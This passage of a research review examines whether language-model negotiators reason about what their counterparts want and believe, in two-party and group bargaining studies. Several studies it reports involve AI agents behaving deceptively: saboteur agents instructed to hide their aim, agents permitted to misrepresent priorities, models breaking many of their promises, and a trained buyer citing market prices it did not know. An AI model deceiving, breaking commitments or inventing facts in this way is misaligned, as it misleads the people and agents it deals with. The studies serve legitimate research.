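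The test doesn't measure hidden preferences either. CaSiNo gives each player a fixed order of preference before the negotiation begins. But in the printed example, one player's label changes from food first to firewood first in the fourth round, when the player asks for less food while still wanting all the firewood. A model that treated this as a concession and kept food first would be marked wrong, even if food was the player's actual first preference.

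The models in that study are long out of date. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, on some of the same dialogues in five languages. It also used false-belief questions from FanToM. Most models did better on the second-order questions than on the first-order ones, so a higher order does not always make a question harder. In both studies the model only observes the dialogues and never has to make an offer.

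### Deals that both sides could have improved

In *Mind or Message* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues had models do the negotiating themselves, with preferences that the researchers knew and the other side did not. Two agents negotiated a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, each with five possible levels. Each agent had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each one mattered to it.

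Two of the issues matter much more to one side than to the other, so the agents can trade them. They want opposite things on a third issue and care about it equally. They want the same thing on a fourth, as an employer and a recruit might both want an early start. The last issue hardly matters to either side.

There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, few enough for a program to score them all and find the Pareto frontier. Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations over 40 such scenarios. They swapped which model took which side, and either told the agents to be honest about their priorities or said they could misrepresent them.

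The agents reached agreement in 154 negotiations (96.2%), after about six turns on average. Only one of those deals (0.7%) was on the Pareto frontier. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, 76.6% of the deals did not set the level that was best for both. The table compares the agents' deals with the average of all deals that both sides would have accepted.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
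|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Shared interest met | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The frontier figure is the least informative, though it looks the worst, because very few deals are on the frontier and none of the outcomes in de Weerd and colleagues' experiment with students reached it either. The result on the shared interest is more informative, because neither side had to give anything up to settle that issue well, and the agents still did no better than chance. They did beat chance on joint value by a few points. Deception explains little of the loss, which was 19.5% when the agents had to be honest and 21.6% when they could mislead.

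People also tend to assume conflict on issues where the two sides agree, a mistake psychologists call the incompatibility bias. Li and colleagues did not test people on these scenarios, so it is unclear whether people would have done better. They also do not name the two model families that negotiated or the model that answered their questions afterwards, which makes it hard to say how far the results apply to current models.

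### What each side thought of the other

The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and had a model read them and report what a negotiator wanted. They asked nine versions of the question for each side of each negotiation, or 2,880 questions in all. Because the transcript stays the same, a consistent difference between the answers to two versions must come from the change in the question.

When the model answered as one of the negotiators, it named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the shared interest as shared only 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the other side's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. The estimates were probably too high, because a change in the question that raised them slightly also increased the error by the same amount. An agent that overestimates what the other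 side needs will concede more than it has to.

The projection test explains part of the trouble. The reader is an outsider with a stake in deals of this kind, and only the outsider's own points change between versions of the test. The reader named a negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its own points matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when they were inverted. It was partly assuming that the negotiator wanted the same things it did.

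The score was 53.8% in the baseline version for outsiders, so most of the shift came from the version with matching points, where projection gave the right answer. In the actual talks, however, the two sides always have different top priorities, so an agent that projects its own onto its counterpart will always be wrong. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone had less effect, changing accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior had none.

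One of the nine versions is second-order. In it, Li and colleagues asked a negotiator what its counterpart believed the negotiator's top priority was, then compared the answer with the belief the counterpart had reported. The two matched 72.5% of the time, although the counterpart's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. On the face of it, the model was better at second-order beliefs than at first-order ones.

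A negotiator that assumed its priorities were obvious and always named its real one would have matched the counterpart's belief only when the counterpart was right, which was 51.2% of the time. The second-order answers scored 21.3 points higher, and those points must come from the 48.8% of cases in which the counterpart was wrong. The answers therefore matched at least 43% of the mistaken beliefs, about twice what guessing would achieve.

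However, a single model answered every question for both sides. When it predicted the counterpart's belief, it was predicting its own answer to a similar question about the same transcript, so some of the 72.5% may reflect the model's consistency with itself. Two agents built on different models might predict each other less well.

The result still shows that a higher-order question isn't always harder than a first-order one. Both sides have seen the conversation, so a reader can often tell from it what the counterpart must have concluded. The first-order question has fewer layers, but its answer is harder to infer because it depends on a private table that the counterpart never showed anyone.

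More accurate inference was associated with only slightly better deals. Li and colleagues split the negotiations in half by how accurate the reader's answers were. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The more accurate half also met the shared interest more often (26.7% against 18.8%). But the reader answered from the transcript afterwards, and the negotiators themselves may have inferred more or less than the reader did.

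### Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted

Researchers can separate inferring from using more cleanly by telling an agent what its counterpart wants and observing how it uses the information. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-235B in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026) and repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, trade-in and warranty. In some conditions, one or both get a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with instructions to use it for their own benefit.

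The table gives Qwen's average results over 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

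Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller did slightly worse, by an amount small enough to be due to chance, and showed no sign of the gain a competent seller should have made. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016.

The buyer's gain with Qwen may be smaller than it looks. The averages in a second experiment exclude failed negotiations, and if the averages here do too, they don't reflect the extra failures. Counting each failure as zero would give the buyer 0.57 when neither side was informed and 0.56 when the seller was. With DeepSeek-R1 the failure rate hardly changed, so the buyer would still gain. Either way, the informed seller did no better.

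The reasoning the models wrote before each move shows that they had taken in the information. Before anyone had made an offer, for example, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual service plans. But when agents made offers that moved towards what they thought the other side wanted, those offers rarely gained them anything on their own priorities.

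Sellers did this most. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

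The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because every agent was told that making a deal was important and that any deal above its reservation value was better than none. But Qwen's buyers had the same instructions and tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek's buyers were more accommodating, so only the sellers' behaviour was consistent across the two models.

As a remedy, Cosentino and colleagues then had the agents write down, before each offer, something to concede and something to demand in return. For informed agents using Qwen, this brought deals no closer to the Pareto frontier, and failures rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a concession on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back down to $5,000. Each trade made sense on its own, but together they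 made no progress toward a deal.

When both sides knew each other's preferences, they found better deals, and the average distance from the Pareto frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053. However, knowing more than the other side gave no reliable advantage.

### Why the two studies disagree about inference

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that models understand their counterparts well but fail to act on that understanding, while Li and colleagues found that the understanding itself was poor. Most of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measured understanding.

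In the car sale, an informed agent's instructions include the other side's preferences, so it can report them correctly without inferring anything. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 for accuracy on the study's measure. Uninformed agents, which are the fair comparison with Li and colleagues' negotiators, scored clearly lower but still above chance.

Even the uninformed agents had an easier task than Li and colleagues' reader. Every buyer in the car sale wants a lower price and every seller wants a higher one, so an agent can get some preferences right before the other side writes anything. An agent also received credit for getting the direction right on any of the counterpart's top five preferences. The reader had to pick the most important of five issues, as determined by points that a program had assigned. It also had less dialogue to work from, because its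 negotiations lasted about six turns, whereas those over the car could run past thirty.

The car sale therefore provides evidence about whether models use what they know about a counterpart, but little about whether they can find it out. Li and colleagues' figures are a better guide to the second question, at least for the models they used.

### Models that did use what they knew

Stronger models have made better use of the same kind of help. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (May 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 13 models negotiate a single price with a simulated counterpart whose reservation value, urgency and aggressiveness were hidden. They repeated the negotiations for some of the models with two kinds of help. One was the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to these hidden facts, given the conversation so far, and the other was the facts themselves.

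They then measured how much the help narrowed the gap between each model and a near-optimal strategy. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed 1% of the gap, while the facts closed more than the whole gap, which is possible because the strategy is only approximately optimal. For Grok 4.20, the probabilities closed 18% and the facts closed nearly all the rest. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, gained almost nothing from either, and 98% of its gap remained.

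The stronger models could evidently use facts about a counterpart that they knew for certain. They had more trouble deciding what to do when the facts were only probable, even when perfect inference was done for them. Accurate beliefs did not guarantee good results. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models but won 60% of the available surplus, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

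This can be reconciled with the car sale. In a negotiation over price alone, a seller who knows the most that Ben will pay knows what to ask for. A seller who has a ranked list of Ben's preferences over ten terms still has to find a combination that Ben will accept and that is worth more to the seller than the alternatives. The car sale also used older models.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that models can reach efficient deals when they know how each side's profit is calculated. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The prompts gave the formulas for both sides' profits, but only the buyer knew the actual demand. The agents captured 95.4% of the available joint profit, before counting the cost of delay, and the most capable models captured 98.9%.

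Li and colleagues' agents lost about a fifth of the value available to them. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a good part of that loss came from not knowing what the other side wanted. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models in Liang and Xu's study also accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties, a mistake that a basic check of the arithmetic would have caught.

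### Training a small model to look ahead

If poor theory of mind holds an agent back, strengthening it should improve the agent's deals. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in August with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, as part of their SocialRL training method. On every turn, the model had to infer what its counterpart wanted, choose a move, and predict how the counterpart would respond.

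Adding these steps to the prompt made the model worse. The researchers then trained two versions of it on negotiations by GPT-5.2. One learned only from GPT-5.2's moves, and the other also learned from the inferences and predictions GPT-5.2 wrote alongside them. The table shows average scores on four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the agents divide books, hats and balls, and in Craigslist, they haggle over second-hand goods.

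| Task | Untrained | Steps in the prompt | Trained on moves | Trained on moves, inferences and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Training on the inferences and predictions helped on every task, but more than half of the improvement over training on moves alone came from Craigslist. The study did not train a version on any other kind of written reasoning, such as arithmetic about the offers, so part of the benefit may come from learning to reason before acting, whatever the reasoning is about.

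Hua and colleagues also compared inferring a counterpart's preferences with predicting its next move. The untrained model was already fairly good at inferring preferences, with 62% accuracy, and training raised this to between 63% and 71%. It predicted the next move correctly about 54% of the time, and training added roughly 30 percentage points. Among the trained versions, those that predicted moves better also got better deals, while accuracy about preferences had little relation to the score.

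That makes sense, since Ana can know what Ben wants and still not know whether he will accept 60, make a counter-offer or leave. It also fits an older result from Chan and colleagues. When they added the correct desires and beliefs to the prompt, Claude 2.1's score for recognising the strategy behind a negotiator's message rose only from 27 to 35 out of 100.

However, the accuracy of the preference inferences varied so little between versions that it could hardly have correlated strongly with anything. Good negotiators may also find their counterparts easier to predict, for example because they make offers that their counterparts are sure to accept, so the correlation doesn't show that predicting moves caused the better deals.

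In the main part of the study, the researchers achieved still better results by rewarding the model for the deals it got, without teaching it anything explicit about its counterpart's mind. Versions trained this way on each of the same four tasks averaged 0.584, although the Craigslist version first learned by copying examples.

The untrained Craigslist buyer mentioned its private target price in 53% of its messages, and its first offer was below that target in only 3% of games. Copying examples cut the mentions to 1% of messages, and the full training raised the share of games with a first offer below the target to 78%. The buyer also picked up a worse habit of citing market prices that it had no information about.

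### Whether the order of belief is the problem

In most of the failures in these two-party negotiations, the agents either made a first-order error, misjudging what the other side wanted, or knew what it wanted and made concessions without getting anything in return. A seller can ask for a higher price in exchange for a better interior without knowing what the buyer thinks the seller wants. For the stronger models, the harder part seems to be acting on beliefs that are only probable. Belief tests rarely measure this because their questions have definite answers.

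Revealing a target price is the most likely example of a second-order failure. A buyer who reveals the price has not considered what the seller will conclude about the buyer. De Weerd and colleagues' simulated agents gained from this kind of reasoning when goals were hidden. But a developer can prevent the worst cases by instructing the model never to disclose the price, and the small Qwen model stopped disclosing it after copying examples.

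None of the studies rules out a further limit at second order. To find one, researchers would have to tell an agent accurately what its counterpart believes about it and see whether its deals improve. No study did this or tested third-order beliefs. There is currently no reason to blame poor two-party deals on a failure to nest beliefs more deeply, so evidence that such failures hurt models' performance in negotiation would have to come from larger groups.

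## Language models in negotiations of three or more parties

If weak reasoning about nested beliefs hurts models in negotiations, the effect should be easiest to see in groups. Since 2023, researchers have had groups of model agents bargain over building projects, sort themselves into teams and draft a coalition agreement. The groups often miss deals that would suit nearly everyone. But the studies that measured beliefs at all measured only what agents thought of each other, not what they thought the others thought.

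### The six-party game

Teachers of negotiation use scorable games, in which each party gets a private table showing how many points each possible term is worth to it. Anyone who has all the tables can calculate what a deal is worth to each party. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted one of these games for language models in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023). A company wants to build a sports complex, and five other parties have a stake in it, including a funder, environmentalists and nearby cities that want compensation. The six parties negotiate five issues with three to five options each, giving 720 possible deals.

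Each party has a minimum score, which serves as its reservation value. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the funder. The agents post public messages over 24 turns, and then the company proposes the final deal.

In a smaller version, Ana, Ben and Cho must agree on where to build a warehouse and when to open it. Suppose a deal has to meet Ana's minimum and that of at least one of the others.

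| Deal | Ana (minimum 65) | Ben (minimum 65) | Cho (minimum 55) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port, spring | 100 | 35 | 50 | fails |
| Port, autumn | 80 | 60 | 100 | passes |
| Inland, spring | 70 | 75 | 30 | passes |
| Inland, autumn | 50 | 100 | 80 | fails |

Ana's ideal deal fails because it meets only her own minimum. The inland site with an autumn opening suits Ben and Cho, but Ana blocks it. Of the two deals that pass, Ana prefers the port with an autumn opening. To find that deal, she has to work out what Cho wants, which is a first-order question.

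Abdelnabi and colleagues varied the agents' roles. They told cooperative agents that any deal above their minimum was better than none, and greedy agents to get as many points as they could while still reaching a deal. A saboteur scored more if the talks failed. They told it to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose and others might support. The table shows how often groups of GPT-4 agents, the best in the study, reached a deal.

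| Roles | Games with a deal |
|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy company | 27% |
| Saboteur that chooses its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

Part of the drop with a saboteur may come from a stricter rule. In the cooperative game, a deal could succeed even if it didn't satisfy one of the four parties that had no veto. With a saboteur, it had to satisfy all five other parties.

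### Reaching a deal without negotiating

To test whether theory of mind helped, Abdelnabi and colleagues removed an instruction to infer the other parties' preferences. GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 60%. They ran each version about 20 times, so the difference is about four games and could be due to chance. Before the talks began, they also asked each agent to guess every party's favourite option on each issue. GPT-4 guessed 61% correctly and GPT-3.5 42%.

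These are first-order questions, and the agents could draw only on their own instructions and general knowledge. The game could also call for second-order reasoning. A saboteur has to hide its aim, so it should consider what the company thinks the saboteur wants. To persuade the company to accept a deal, another party might need to know what the company thinks the funder will accept. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not measure beliefs of either kind.

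The game may require little negotiation. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o Mini play the company and propose a final deal without hearing from anyone. It succeeded in nine games out of ten, compared with eight out of ten when all six agents talked. The company can guess a compromise from the public description, which mentions fears for the local dolphins and the other cities' demand for compensation.

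The other parties had no real vote either, because the program counted a party as accepting any deal that met its minimum, even if it might have held out for more. When García and colleagues repeated the test of removing the instruction about preferences, success fell by only one game in ten. Ten games per version are too few to show whether talking helps a little, but they do show that an agent can do well in this game without being good at negotiating.

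### Five parties and a hidden saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TASMAN, a version with real votes. Five parties negotiate five issues with four options each. They take turns proposing a complete deal, and after each proposal the other four vote at the same time and give their reasons in public. A deal needs four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own, so two rejections block it. If nothing passes in 15 rounds, everyone gets their minimum.

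One of the five parties secretly wants the talks to fail. It has a plausible public identity, such as an aviation safety body, and must give reasons consistent with it. The other four are honest. Every game contains at least seven deals that meet the minimums of all four, so they can always reach an agreement without the saboteur's vote.

Sarker and colleagues instructed some of the honest parties to be hard bargainers, who hold out for more than their minimum until they have evidence that the others are unlikely to improve the offer. One set of games has two hard bargainers and the other has one.

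The same five parties play 20 different games in a row. After each game, every agent reads the public record and gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. The record itself does not carry over to the next game, so these scores are all that an agent remembers. Every score starts at 0.5, and the researchers compared three ways of updating it:

- **Reputation formula.** The agent counts good and bad observations of each party, such as a compromise that another party confirms or an unexplained change of mind. A program scales the counts, adds them to running totals that shrink by a tenth after each game, and calculates trust as (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).
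- **Rubric.** The agent scores each party on five kinds of behaviour. One is how often the party's rejection helped sink a deal that failed by a single vote, and another is how often its votes contradict its stated priorities. The new trust score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the score for the latest game.
- **Free judgment.** The agent chooses its own criteria, and the update is the same as for the rubric.

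Under the last two methods, one bad game is not enough to ruin a party's reputation. If a party's reputation starts at 0.5 and it earns 0.1 in its first game, its reputation drops to 0.38, and a second game like that lowers it to about 0.30.

Most of the analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score of their four counterparts in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method, compared with 25% expected from guessing. These agents were good at telling who was obstructing them, whereas agents in the two-party talks that Li and colleagues studied often misjudged what the other side wanted.

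### Trust that agents did not use

Identifying the saboteur did not reliably produce more deals. Some agents received their trust scores with only a short definition, while others also received guidance on what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement, with the range across the three ways of calculating trust.

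| Honest agents' model and group | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 58.0–68.5 |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 41.0–46.5 | 50.5–53.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 43.0–48.5 | 42.5–52.5 |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 45.0–50.5 |

Scores alone never raised agreement by a statistically significant amount. With both scores and guidance, Grok's agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5%. Gemini's rose by up to 16 points compared with no scores, but in the same games it rose by 12 points with scores alone.

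The guidance depended on real trust scores. With the same guidance but random scores, Grok agents agreed in 55.5% of the games with one hard bargainer, and when every score stayed at 0.5 they agreed in 49%. Grok's best result with real scores was at least 13 points higher than either. Sarker and colleagues also gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had formed. In the games with one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the unguided agents, about as much as when guided agents formed their own scores. The unguided agents had formed useful scores but had not used them, much like the car sellers who knew what their buyers wanted but didn't benefit from it.

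The agents' private reasoning shows where deals broke down. In the small example, suppose Cho is the saboteur and Ana proposes the inland site with a spring opening. Ben would get 75, above his minimum of 65, but he votes no because he hopes for an autumn opening, which would give him 100. Cho also votes no, and the deal fails. Ana would never accept the deal Ben is waiting for, so he ends up with 65.

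Near misses like this occurred in about 90% of failed games played by Gemini agents with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and in up to 48% of failed games played by Grok agents. The hard bargainer responsible had usually identified the saboteur, but recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Some agents instead concluded that the saboteur's vote had already blocked the deal, so their own made no difference.

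This is mostly a failure to count votes. The agent already had the first-order belief it needed, that the saboteur would vote no, and only had to infer that one more rejection would block the deal. The hard bargainers' instructions to hold out must also explain some of the failures.

Other models reached agreement without trust scores. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents did so in 94.5% of games, and almost none of those deals fell below a party's minimum. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini and Grok partly because such high rates left little to improve. Their results therefore come from two models that had trouble with this game, and both are well behind the current best.

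TASMAN could reward second-order and third-order reasoning. To predict Ben's vote, Ana might use second-order reasoning and ask what he thinks Cho will do. She might also use third-order reasoning and ask what Ben thinks she thinks Cho wants. If he believes she is still trying to win Cho over, he may expect her next offer to be worse for him and settle now. But each agent's scores covered only its own trust in the others. No agent estimated how much one of the others trusted another, and the researchers did not test whether any could.

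The saboteur also needs second-order beliefs, because it has to track what the other agents believe about its goals. Agents identified Gemini saboteurs in 97% to 99% of assessments and Grok saboteurs in 89% to 96%, so Grok may be somewhat better at hiding its role. Alternatively, Grok may just have been less obstructive, without tracking what the others believed.

### Choosing partners

In many group negotiations, the parties first have to decide whom to work with. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied this with six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents formed teams to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, every agent compared its team with the alternatives, and one agent could switch teams. A game ended when no agent chose to switch or after 30 rounds.

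Guo and colleagues call a set of teams Nash-stable if no agent would rather switch to another team, or work alone, while everyone else stays put. This rules out moves by individuals but not by groups. For example, Ben and Cho might each be unwilling to leave Ana's team on their own but happy to leave together. A different condition, core stability, rules out such joint moves, but the researchers only define it and did not test it.

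They wrote a prompt called Coalition-of-Thought that takes an agent through five steps:

1. List the skills in each team.
2. Look for gaps and overlaps.
3. Estimate how well each team would perform.
4. Estimate the cost of coordinating it.
5. State a preference.

With this prompt, 73.2% of 400 games ended in stable teams, compared with 58.4% for ordinary step-by-step prompting and 41.8% when agents simply stated a preference. Agents also gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% with the simplest prompt. Guo and colleagues argue that this consistency matters more for stability than choosing the best team.

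Calling a team "stable" is a problem here, because every agent would gain by leaving any team. The researchers define a team's value as the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k¹·³ for a team of k agents, and the members share the result equally. By that formula and the published skill scores, each agent is worth at least 0.51 alone. In a pair, the cost is 0.37 and the average skill score can't exceed 0.76, so each member gets less than 0.20. Members of larger teams get even less. The only stable outcome is therefore six agents working alone.

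Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. The 73.2% figure is good evidence that the prompt makes agents more settled in their choices, but not that the agents had no reason to leave.

The game could require second-order beliefs. If Cho will stay in a team only while Cho expects Ana to join, Ana has to consider what Cho thinks Ana intends to do. But the prompt's questions are about skills and costs, not anyone's beliefs or plans, and the researchers did not measure beliefs. The models also date from 2024.

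Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, simulated a more realistic coalition, the government that three parties formed after the 2019 Flemish election. They trained a model on each party's manifesto and had a separate broker agent draft an agreement over four rounds. They traced each clause back to a manifesto and gave a party three points if its proposal survived intact, two if it was weakened, and one if the broker had merged it with another party's.

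The largest party, N-VA, came first in all three runs. This is weak evidence of negotiating skill, because the broker used the same model as N-VA and knew each party's voting power. A party in such talks might well gain from knowing what one rival thinks the other will give up, which is second-order theory of mind, or what that rival expects the party itself to concede in return. Van Mulders and colleagues tracked clauses but did not measure beliefs.

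Groups can also fail to agree for more basic reasons. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had three agents divide five tasks, and the agents agreed in only 1 of 24 trials. The researchers suspect faults in their set-up and the difficulty of getting a small model to settle on one exact division within six rounds. Dividing the tasks could involve guessing what one agent thinks another will accept, but the trials included no test of beliefs.

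### Contracts that agents write themselves

A negotiator can get a counterpart to commit to an action instead of predicting what the counterpart will do. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in July with a version of Colored Trails, the board game de Weerd and colleagues used for their simulated ToM-k agents. The game had only two players, so the results do not directly apply to groups.

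Two players must cross a board of red and blue tiles to reach a goal. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. On some boards, one or both players can reach the goal with their own chips, while on others each needs chips from the other. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus five for every chip left over. In the main version, players can't trade chips directly. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but the promises aren't binding. Across six models, players broke 32% of their promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and the smallest Qwen model broke 94%.

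The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of tiles and who would pay for each, and a program carried it out. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language and the judge decided on each turn whether it applied. A third kind of contract shared out points at the end of the game.

The contract written as a list of tiles worked best. Across all boards, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum, and they made 38% fewer unenforced promises. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached their goals in 79% of games with this contract, 61% without any contract, and 46% with the ordinary-language contract.

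The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many tiles as the lists did, an average of 2.6 of the four tiles the two players needed in each game. But players with these contracts arranged fewer extra payments and often turned down offers, saying they already had a contract. They would have avoided this mistake if they had counted the tiles that still needed paying for.

In principle, binding commitments reduce the need to predict others. Without a contract, Ana has to judge whether Ben intends to keep his promise, which takes first-order theory of mind. His decision may depend on whether he thinks she will keep hers, in which case she needs second-order theory of mind. An enforced contract removes both questions for the tiles it covers. Wyse and colleagues didn't measure either kind of belief, so we can't tell from the better scores how much of the benefit came from having less to predict.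 We would also expect fewer promises when a contract already covers some of the tiles.

Players still need theory of mind while they are negotiating a contract. When one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not, the list of tiles raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but brought the stronger player no significant gain. A stronger player who understood how much the other needed the deal could have asked for something in return.

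With three players, contracts would also create new things to predict. If Ana and Ben sign a contract that Cho hasn't seen, Cho may misjudge what each of them will do next, and Ana may need to know whether Ben thinks Cho suspects anything. That question, which is about a second-order belief, would not arise if all three had to sign the same contract.

### The experiment that is missing

No study appears to have given language models different orders of theory of mind, had them negotiate in a group of three or more, and measured the deals they reached. Several experiments have some of these features. De Weerd and colleagues varied the order and measured the results for three players, but their agents followed fixed rules and were not language models. Mu and colleagues varied the order from zero to two in pairs of language-model agents that shared a goal. They stopped at second order partly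 because they think people seldom reason beyond it. Shao and colleagues varied the order for the manager of a five-agent team, but the team was cooperating rather than bargaining.

Two further studies cover games outside group negotiation. In *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), models play a cooperative card game by giving each other hints. The researchers scored first-order theory of mind by how well a player understood the purpose of a hint, and second-order by how well the player giving the hint predicted that understanding. They measured both alongside the game score but did not vary them. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) varies the order by prompting models to reason at different levels in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. This game has no third party to think about.

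Adding different orders of theory of mind to one of the existing group games might not reveal much. Every message in both scorable games is public, so third-order beliefs about what was said would seldom differ from lower-order ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggested private communication as a next step in 2023. Third-order reasoning would be more likely to affect the outcome of a game with private conversations.
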